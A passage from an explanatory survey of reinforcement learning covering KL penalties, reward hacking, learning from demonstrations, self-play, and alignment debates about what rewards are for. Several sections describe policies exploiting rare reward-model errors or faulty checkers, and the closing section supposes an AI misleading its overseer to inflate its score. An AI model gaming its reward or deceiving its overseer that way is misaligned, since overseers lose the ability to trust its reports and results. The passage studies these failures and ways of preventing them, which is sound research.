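*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the penalty for each *token*, a word or part of a word, as approximately

β × (log π(token) − log π₀(token))

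If the trained model gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference model gives it 5%, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. This penalty applies at each token, whereas the reward model's score is normally given only at the end of the answer.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested the KL penalty by training a language model on the scores of a small reward model and judging the results with a larger, more reliable one. The reference policy scored 16.37 with the larger model. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81.

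The penalty may do no more than limit the amount of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a comparison between an explicit penalty and stopping training once the policy reaches a given divergence. At the same divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. Stopping early may therefore give much of the same protection.

### When rare errors are enormous

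A policy can get around a KL penalty by behaving normally nearly all the time and occasionally producing something with an extremely high score. Whether this works depends on how large the reward model's worst errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

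Suppose that, for answers from the reference policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. A new policy copies the reference 99% of the time and gives one of these answers in the remaining 1%. Its average measured reward rises by at least 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The KL divergence is about

0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.15

The policy can do better still by producing errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000. The gain is again at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Going further into the tail can make the gain arbitrarily large and the penalty arbitrarily small, while nearly all the policy's answers are no better than before. The formula for the best policy also fails in this case, because Z is infinite for every β.

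The trick doesn't work if the chance of an error above t is exp(−t). Answers with an error above 1,000 are then so rare that giving them 1% of the time produces a divergence of about 10, and going further into the tail doesn't reduce the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the true value of the best policy as high as one likes.

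They looked for heavy tails in two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for sequences of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence.

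So the theorem describes a possible failure, not one that Kwa and colleagues observed. Other policies can also score well, and training may not find the ones that hack the reward. But the reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward. A right-or-wrong mark is already capped, although a policy can still exploit a faulty checker.

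### Similar actions that lead to different places

A policy can also stay close to the reference policy in each action and still lead to very different outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that controls insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The program learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, which barely changes its action probabilities. But the effects accumulate, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

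Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising differences in the *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequencies of states and actions that GAIL also tries to match. In place of the KL divergence, they use the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*. This is the average, over the steps that the new policy takes, of

(how often the new policy takes the step / how often the reference policy takes it) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. For a step that the new policy takes 1,000 times as often as the reference does, the logarithm is only 6.9, so χ² discourages extreme departures much more strongly than KL does.

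They also prove a guarantee. Suppose the measured and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over the steps that the reference policy takes. If the new policy never takes a step that the reference policy never takes, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and in its standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8, a measured gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the same gain required a χ² of 4, the bound would be −0.38, so the policy might have become worse. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee of this kind in general.

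The bound also limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting rare, enormous errors. If the measured reward has a finite variance under the reference policy, a small χ² allows only a small rise in the average measured reward. In the example with a 1/t³ tail, the policy that exploits errors above 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² of about 100,000.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, as in GAIL. They then lower the training reward for steps that are unusual for the reference policy.

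The method was tested with rewards known to cause hacking. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, so −1.15 is better than −1.33.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
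| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The KL penalty prevented the worst results in all four tasks, but it barely improved on the reference policy in the glucose and pandemic tasks. Penalising differences from the states the reference policy visits worked better in all four. Even so, the pandemic policy remained far worse than one trained on the true reward, so a better penalty does not remove the need for a better reward. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer with only the flawed reward could not do.

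For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising visited states is the same as penalising answers. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, χ² scored slightly higher than KL (16.94 against 16.81). The choice should matter more for a language model that uses tools over many turns, because small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

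The case for a KL penalty is weaker when a rule checks the answers, because there is no reward model to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves the penalty out, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *UloRL* (2025) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also train without the penalty.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives a 96% success rate on a problem that the starting model solves once in a thousand attempts. If a problem needs a kind of reasoning that the starting model would produce only once in a million attempts, the success rate is just 2%. A penalty of this size is therefore nearly harmless when training makes an existing skill more reliable, but it can block a skill that is almost absent at the start.

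DAPO, which trains without the penalty, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from nearly zero to 50%, compared with 30% for the ordinary version of GRPO. This shows that a model can learn a great deal without it, but not that removing the penalty helped. The developers tested five other changes, such as discarding groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, and these account for the whole rise from 30% to 50%. They did not report a separate test of removing the penalty.

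DAPO also restrains the model by *clipping* each update, as PPO does. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% before the model generates new answers. It limits the speed of change but not the total, so a token could become about 140 times as likely after 20 rounds of 28% growth.

Other developers have kept the KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes its use in REINFORCE++ and in training the Kimi models. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it to limit drift and stabilise training when there is little data. The penalty may be more useful when no rule can check the answer. In experiments on mathematical proofs, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewarded a model according to the probability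 it gave to a reference answer. The model's written reasoning tended to shrink away, and a stronger KL penalty helped to preserve it.

The success of training recipes without a penalty also weakens an argument by Korbak and colleagues. They suggested that training with the penalty works because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence was that maximising reward alone makes text degenerate, while matching a target distribution without reinforcement learning works about as well as training with the penalty. Reasoning models are now evidence that training on reward alone need not ruin a language model, at least when a rule checks the answers.

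### Staying close without a penalty

One reason may be that reinforcement learning tends to keep the model fairly close to its starting point anyway. The model learns from its own answers, so each update changes how often it does things it already does. Supervised training on someone else's answers can pull it towards text it would hardly ever have written.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, then tested how much of their earlier ability the models had kept on unrelated tasks. Among models that performed similarly on the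 new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp loss of other abilities.

The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting. It explained 71% of the variation among the language models and 96% in a much smaller experiment with pictures of digits. In that experiment, a network had to classify each digit as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture, so many ways of answering were equally good. Supervised training on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But when the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest divergence, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

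Training a model on its own answers therefore seems to help because it usually leads to a solution close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers instead of pushing the model away from them. The model still stayed close to the original, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than learning from mistakes. In a simplified setting, they prove that policy-gradient training without a KL penalty converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. A very weak KL penalty would select the same policy.

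This is good evidence that an explicit penalty is often unnecessary to preserve a model's other abilities. It is less reassuring about long training runs, because a model that stays closer to its starting point than a supervised model does can still move far from it. DAPO's developers observed that theirs could, and in early runs its answers to the same question became nearly identical.

The tendency also concerns solutions with equal reward, so it offers little protection against a faulty reward. In the example with three actions, C earns more than B, so a learner without a penalty will eventually prefer C if it tries C often enough. If C is an exploit, starting from an imitation of people only delays its discovery.

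## Starting from demonstrations, or doing without them

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to one that imitates people throughout training. Demonstrations can also play a smaller role, helping the learner get its first rewards, after which it learns from the task reward alone.

Suppose behavioural cloning produces a policy that takes the right action 90% of the time at each step of the 20-step lock. It opens the lock with probability 0.9²⁰, or about one try in eight, whereas an untrained policy succeeds about once in a million tries. The cloned policy still usually fails, but it succeeds often enough to be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. A group of 16 attempts has an 87% chance of containing a success, and plain REINFORCE with the same small step size as before would raise the success rate from 12% to 50% in roughly 700 attempts.

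### Four ways to use a recording

Cloning first and then training on the task reward is the simplest method, but it uses the recordings only at the start. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, explain why this wastes information. Their simulated robot hand had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The cloned policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Once reinforcement learning had made the grip reliable, the recordings of good swings would have been useful again.

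Their method, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), therefore keeps a cloning term in every update and lets it fade:

update = policy gradient + w Σ ∇ log π(a\* | s\*)

w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × (largest advantage in the latest batch)

Here k counts the updates so far. The factor 0.95ᵏ is 1 at the start, 0.08 after 50 updates and 0.006 after 100. Early in training, the demonstrator's actions are probably at least as good as the policy's. Later they may be worse, and a cloning term that never faded would hold the policy back.

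Algorithms that learn from stored steps can also put the demonstrations in their *replay memory*, alongside the learner's own experience. Suppose a Q-learner has one recording of the lock being opened, and all its estimates start at zero. The last step of the recording earns 1, so the estimate for the last action rises. Each further round of updates passes some of that value back to the action before. Eventually the estimated return for the right first action reaches 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, while the estimate for the wrong one is still zero. The learner can then open the lock on its first attempt. A neural network is less dependable than a table because it may give high estimates to wrong actions that nobody has tried.

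The fourth method starts some practice episodes partway through a demonstration. If the learner starts after 19 correct actions, it succeeds half the time. REINFORCE needs about 130 such attempts to make the last action 90% reliable, and practice can then begin one step earlier. Working back to the beginning takes fewer than 10,000 attempts. The engineer must be able to set the environment to any state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

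*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) combined the last two methods with a cloning term. The term applies only where the critic estimates that the demonstrator's action is better than the policy's, so it switches off as the policy improves, without a preset schedule. With 100 demonstrations per task, a simulated robot arm learned to push a block to a target four times as fast as a learner without demonstrations, and to slide a puck twice as fast, although only seven of the 100 sliding demonstrations had succeeded.

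On a third task, lifting a block to a point in the air, the learner without demonstrations never succeeded. To cope with rare rewards, it also learned from each failed episode as if the block's final position had been the target. But random movements almost never grasp a block, so the block stayed on the table and the learner got no practice at lifting. Demonstrations provided the missing examples of grasping.

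### Twenty-five demonstrations for a robot hand

Rajeswaran and colleagues measured how much time demonstrations save when training a simulated hand with 24 controllable joints. They collected 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The table gives the hours of robot practice needed to reach a 90% success rate.

| Task | Demonstrations and a reward for success only | Hand-shaped reward, no demonstrations | Reward for success only, no demonstrations |
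|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammer a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16 | never |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The cloned policies usually failed by themselves, so neither imitation nor the simple task reward alone would have been enough for the first three tasks. The shaped reward also worked, but it took careful design and produced worse behaviour. The hand held the hammer oddly and unlatched the door with strange wrist movements. When the ball's size and weight were changed, the policy trained with demonstrations performed much better. The experimenters attribute this to the demonstrators, whose ways of handling objects were already robust.

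The pen result needs some caution because the 3.3 hours do not include the training behind its demonstrations. People found the pen hard to turn in virtual reality, so the demonstrations came from a policy that the researchers had already trained at length with a shaped reward. All the hours are also simulated, though *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later reported that DAPG sped up learning on real robot hands.

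Demonstrations recorded in advance may not be enough for harder physical tasks. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person can take over a real robot when it goes wrong, and the robot stores the correction and learns from it. One comparison covered three tasks: flipping an object in a pan, inserting a computer's memory stick, and fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms. Without human help, the robot failed at all three. With 200 demonstrations in memory, it flipped the object every time and inserted the memory stick 48% of the time, but never fitted the panel. When a person corrected it during training, it succeeded every time at the last two tasks, despite starting with far fewer demonstrations. Imitating a similar number of demonstrations and corrections, without a task reward, led to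 success rates of 29% for the memory stick and 41% for the panel.

Like DAgger, corrections help because they cover the states that the robot's own mistakes lead to. The task reward then favours behaviour that is better than the person's, which imitation cannot do. Across all the tasks where the researchers measured completion time, the robot averaged 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for policies trained by imitation.

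These tasks were fairly short, and *RL-100* (2025) points out that the experimenters also restricted the robot's movements. *Res-HIL* (2026) found that HIL-SERL failed completely on two tasks with cables. Its own method, which also combines demonstrations with corrections, succeeded 92% of the time on one of them within the training budget. On another task, the robot trained with HIL-SERL inserted a lid in the prescribed way in 84% of trials and pushed it through the opening in the rest. A reward for getting the lid in would have counted both as successes.

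Fewer recordings may be enough if something other than a person can supply the corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces human interventions with automatic ones. On five of six tasks, its robot reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which started with 20 demonstrations. Even many recordings can be too few without a helpful reward. On two simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations in memory, Tsao and colleagues found that rewarding success alone worked much worse than combining that reward with one from a discriminator.

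### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Developers of language models usually start from demonstrations as well. They train a pretrained model to predict worked solutions, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*, and then use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this for R1 but skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero.

Supervised training clearly helps when the model would otherwise almost never earn a reward. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game and a navigation task. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model did not follow the required format well enough for the checker to reward it, but reinforcement learning worked after some supervised training.

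Demonstrations can also supply habits that reinforcement learning then strengthens. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two three-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on a number puzzle. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did. Training Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning led it to improve about as much as Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones. This fits DAPG's results, in which cloned policies that usually failed were still good starting points.

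Too much supervised training can lower a model's final score after reinforcement learning, even if it raises the score beforehand. Suppose a model takes an unusual but effective approach to a problem 5% of the time. A group of 16 answers then has a 56% chance of including that approach. If imitating more conventional solutions reduces the 5% to 0.01%, the group's chance falls to 0.16%, and reinforcement learning will rarely have an opportunity to strengthen the approach.

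In one case, Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that had overfitted its supervised examples, and the model could not recover the ability to handle new versions of the task. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, report a related problem in models that reason about images. Supervised training taught the models to imitate the appearance of an expert model's reasoning, including long and hesitant steps that contributed little, and this hindered later reinforcement learning.

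At the end of a supervised stage, I would therefore judge the model by the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts rather than by its average score, because those problems give reinforcement learning successful attempts to reward.

### Finishing a partial solution

Developers can give the model the first part of a solution and let it finish, instead of teaching it to write the whole solution. This is the language-model version of restarting from a demonstrated state, and it needs no special simulator because the state is the text so far. If the learner starts the lock after 10 right actions, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and if it starts after 16, it succeeds once in 16.

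Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025) use this in *UFT* (unified fine-tuning). The model receives part of a correct solution as a hint and earns a reward if it completes the answer correctly. A supervised term also trains it to predict the hint. The hints get shorter during training, until the model has to solve the whole problem. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, UFT can reduce the amount of experience needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the solution.

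*POPE* (2026), by Qu, Setlur and colleagues, uses partial solutions only as guidance and does not train the model to reproduce them. It mixes guided and unguided versions of hard problems, and reports that what the model learns with guidance carries over to the unguided versions. This transfer is not guaranteed, because a learner could become good at finishing solutions and still never produce the opening steps. For example, a learner that always started opening a lock at step 16 would learn nothing about the first 15 steps.

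### A teacher that has seen the solution

*On-policy distillation* gives a model feedback on every word of its answer, rather than a single right-or-wrong reward for the whole answer. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer. A second model, the teacher, then computes probabilities for the next word at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like DAgger, this corrects the learner in situations that its own choices led to.

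The teacher is usually a stronger model, but it need not be. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one unaided, especially if it has seen a worked solution, a demonstration or a failed test. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses this to make a model its own teacher. The student receives only the problem, while the teacher, which is the same model, also receives a correct solution. The teacher only scores the student's words.

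The loss is the average, over the words of the student's answer, of

KL(teacher's next-word probabilities ‖ student's next-word probabilities)

Suppose the right next word is "subtract", and the student gives it a probability of 1%. The teacher, which has seen the solution, gives it 60%. The update increases the student's score for that word in proportion to the difference, 0.59. It does so even if every answer in the group is wrong, when GRPO's advantages would all be zero. The demonstration therefore helps without the student having to copy its wording.

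Because the teacher sees an answer that the student will never have, it might favour a correct step that nobody could have justified without that answer. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions always showing the teacher the complete solution, a practice it says later methods adopted without justification. It is also unclear whether the teacher is better because of the information in the solution or because any added context of this kind changes how the model behaves, a question that *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior* (2026) raises.

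### Go without human games

The best-known evidence against demonstrations comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with only the rules (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

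The two programs differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human moves. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The network remained better at predicting professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some standard human sequences and later abandoned some of them in favour of its own. It was slow to learn ladders, a pattern of captures that human beginners learn early.

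This experiment compares self-play with imitation alone, so it does not show that a program that first imitated people and then trained by self-play would have ended up weaker. AlphaGo Master was such a program, and it lost 89 of 100 games to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. However, Master also used hand-designed board features, so the human games may not be why it was weaker.

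A reward for winning works in Go because self-play lets even an untrained program earn it. Two untrained copies play terribly, but one of them still wins, so each game gives some information about which moves were better. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and it keeps winning about half the time. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this kind of self-play close to the original inspiration of artificial intelligence, because the system teaches itself from a blank slate.

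AlphaGo Zero also learned from an imitation signal, which came from its own search. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the search result, so the demonstrator was the same network with more computation. The survey of on-policy distillation mentions extra computation as another advantage that a model can have when teaching itself.

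*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. It learned without human games or a comparable search, and beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training that included about 45,000 years of play. The designers rewarded it for winning, but also for gaining gold and experience, staying healthy and destroying towers, and they penalised dying. They used their knowledge of the game to choose these terms, so people guided the learning without demonstrating anything.

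AlphaStar, by contrast, relied heavily on human games to learn StarCraft, even though StarCraft also has a winner and a loser. Playing an equally strong opponent ensures that the learner gets some rewards, but not that it tries every useful strategy.

### Cars that learned to drive among copies of themselves

Driving is a better test of what human data contributes, because a good driver has to coordinate with other people. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human data in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy controlled up to 150 road users in each simulated world and drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. It then beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, including one built from recordings of real traffic.

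In long simulations among cautious copies of itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years and over three million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The comparison is rough, since the simulated cars shared a single policy and faced none of the problems of real cameras and sensors.

Like OpenAI Five, Gigaflow received plenty of guidance through its reward. It was rewarded for reaching goals, keeping to its lane and facing the right way, and penalised for collisions, running red lights and accelerating sharply. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned terms in it and regard that tuning as the kind of work that demonstrations can replace.

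They tested this with a much simpler reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. One policy learned by self-play on this reward alone. Another also had a KL penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate human drivers, using as little as 30 minutes of recordings. They then had each policy drive a car among recorded human traffic. The table also includes a system that learned mainly by imitation.

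| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions in human traffic | Off the road in human traffic | Collisions among copies | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.725 |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 0.755 |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The collisions were also milder, as the share with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy without human data drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, because discounting made arriving early worth more. Its episodes took 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the policy with the penalty. But the penalty made the car leave the road more often, and ten minutes of data gave a lower overall success rate than none.

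The recorded drivers could not react to the car being tested. They moved as they had around the human-driven car in the recording, which favours a policy that drives like that human. This probably accounts for some of the gain in human traffic, but it cannot explain why collisions among copies of the policy also fell.

The imitation system resembled people most but was less safe than the policy with the penalty, so human likeness and safety are partly separate. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Guiding self-play with a large model of human driving raised the realism score from 0.710 to 0.741. The model itself scored 0.766 but was slower to run. With this guidance, removing the reward for reaching the goal did not make performance worse.

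Gigaflow scored 0.62 for realism, but its training never used the benchmark's maps, so the score is weak evidence of how it compares with these policies. Later work suggests that its success on the road benchmarks is not easy to repeat. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on the main set of test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Their models were a tenth of the size and had far less practice, so this is not a fair test of self-play.

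Their failures show what cars learn about traffic rules from a task reward. The reward had no term for stop signs. The cars mostly learned to stop at one when another vehicle was approaching, because a collision lowered their reward, and to drive through when the junction was empty. The researchers had wanted this, since most such signs in Tartu mean "give way", but the benchmark counted it as a violation. At red lights, the reward penalised crossing a line painted across the incoming lane, so some cars used the oncoming lane to avoid it. Imitation would discourage this even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

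### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton generalise from results like these in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, the knowledge systems can extract from human data is approaching a limit. A system that imitates human reasoning may also inherit its mistakes. One trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newtonian mechanics, and would have had to make predictions, run experiments and learn from the results to get beyond it.

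Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their actions. Rewards should come from measured effects, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and not from a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its effects. People's feedback would still adjust which measurements the agent is rewarded for. This resembles the two searches of the optimal reward problem, with user satisfaction as the score in the outer search.

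The essay builds on an earlier, broader claim from *Reward Is Enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities associated with intelligence. On this view, an agent would even learn to imitate for itself, because watching others can help it earn more reward.

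The lock is consistent with this claim, because a reward for opening it is enough if the learner has a few million attempts. But the paper puts no limit on how much experience a learner might need, which an engineer has to know. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that a single number cannot adequately represent several conflicting objectives. Sans, in *Entry #3*, accuses the 2025 essay of dismissing profound difficulties and relying on speculative language.

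Silver and Sutton's own main example used demonstrations. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, learned from about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million more by reinforcement learning. This supports the essay's view that further progress comes from experience, which supplied nearly all the data, but it doesn't support the idea that a system can skip learning from human demonstrations.

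The same is true of language models that invent their own exercises. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two such systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems that are just difficult enough for another copy. Neither system uses problems written by people, but both start from models pretrained on human text. In Go, the rules control which examples enter the training data and anchor the reward to something outside the model. The survey reports that self-play of the kind these language models use tends to collapse unless something does both.

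By late 2026, researchers were still trying to train driving agents without human data. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without demonstrations. It gives each kind of road user its own physics, goals and rewards, whereas Gigaflow used the same physics for all of them. This may well make traffic more realistic, but it again replaces recordings with design work.

### Where demonstrations made a difference

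Whether a learner needs demonstrations depends most clearly on whether it can get some reward by its own efforts. Nair and colleagues' robot could push a block by accident, so demonstrations only made learning faster, but it could not lift one by accident, so demonstrations were essential for that task. They are also essential for a language model that fails every attempt at a problem. They are least needed in self-play games, where even a very weak player wins half the time because its opponent is equally weak.

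This explains less well why StarCraft needed human games and Dota apparently did not. The difference may be due partly to Dota's designers putting their knowledge into the reward, and partly to the amount of practice. I suspect that enough computation would make demonstrations unnecessary in many games, but the lock shows that the amount needed can grow exponentially.

More computation does not help when success depends on human conventions, as it does in seven-player Diplomacy. For example, no amount of self-play can reveal which side of the road people drive on. Driving falls somewhere between Diplomacy and Go, because self-play teaches drivers to avoid other cars, but how much of a gap feels comfortable is partly a custom.

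Demonstrations are most likely to do harm when the task reward is reliable, the learner can already earn it, and the best behaviour is far from anything people do. Go met all three conditions. Even then, the harm comes mainly from staying close to the demonstrations for too long, which can be avoided by using an imitation term whose weight shrinks during training. It is harder to recover when a supervised stage has already removed useful alternatives from the learner's behaviour.

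Predicting how many demonstrations a task needs remains difficult. In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments, the realism score stopped improving beyond 30 minutes of human driving data. They found that figure by training policies on several amounts of data, and they know of no method that would have predicted it.

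## Should a reward state the goal or only train the system?

A system trained with a shaping reward or an imitation term is no longer trained on the task reward alone. Some researchers see such additions as temporary help that should be removed before training ends. Others think a reward never had to state the goal. The dispute comes from *AI alignment*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. It affects whether researchers should try to write better objectives or to learn what training does to a network.

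### Hints that fade away

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes the statement of the problem as fixed. Suppose an AI system drafts an email and a person, the *overseer*, scores the draft. Nearly every possible string of characters is nonsense, so an untrained system would almost never score well. The overseer could help by giving partial credit for real words. Christiano thinks such help is important but wants to keep it separate from the reward. On this view, partial credit, shaping and demonstrations are all *hints*. The system should rely on them early in training and move gradually to the actual reward:

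training reward = task reward + w × hint, with w falling to zero

With this schedule, the bicycle would eventually stop receiving reward for riding in circles. The imitation term that Rajeswaran and colleagues used for their robot hand fades in the same way.

Christiano says the reward that remains has to include the overseer's predictions about long-term effects, because nobody can train a system on episodes that last 40 years. He doesn't require the reward to match people's preferences perfectly, but if two outcomes have the same expected reward, the system should be unable to predict which one people would prefer. The system then can't deliberately exploit differences between the reward and people's preferences, because it can't tell where the two differ.

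Some additions to the reward should stay until training ends. If the robot dog's engineer removed the style reward near the end, further training might bring back the violent foot vibrations that let the robot match the commanded speeds almost perfectly in simulation. The engineer wants the finished robot to have a smooth gait, so by Christiano's standard the style reward belongs in the problem statement. The same recordings can be either a hint or part of the goal, depending on what the designer wants.

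### A chisel need not look like the statue

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner takes a different view of what a reward is for, based on what the update does. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If nothing in the network represented the button, there was no button-seeking behaviour to strengthen. Turner therefore expects the robot to learn to put rubbish away rather than to try to get the button pressed.

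Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He predicts that training with policy gradients will not usually produce one. He separately claims that a reward does not express how good an outcome is and should not be read as a goal.

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), also by Turner, compares a reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat makes the next stage easier to teach, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake.

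The essay criticizes a two-step plan for alignment, in which researchers first write an objective that captures what people want (*outer alignment*) and then get the system to adopt it (*inner alignment*). Turner thinks the first step may be harder than the whole problem. Suppose designers who want an AI to make diamonds train it to care about how many diamonds an expert would expect from its plans. The AI then gains from any plan that misleads the expert into expecting more diamonds. Turner would rather produce an AI that cares about diamonds directly, so that the designers don't need a score that is impossible to game.

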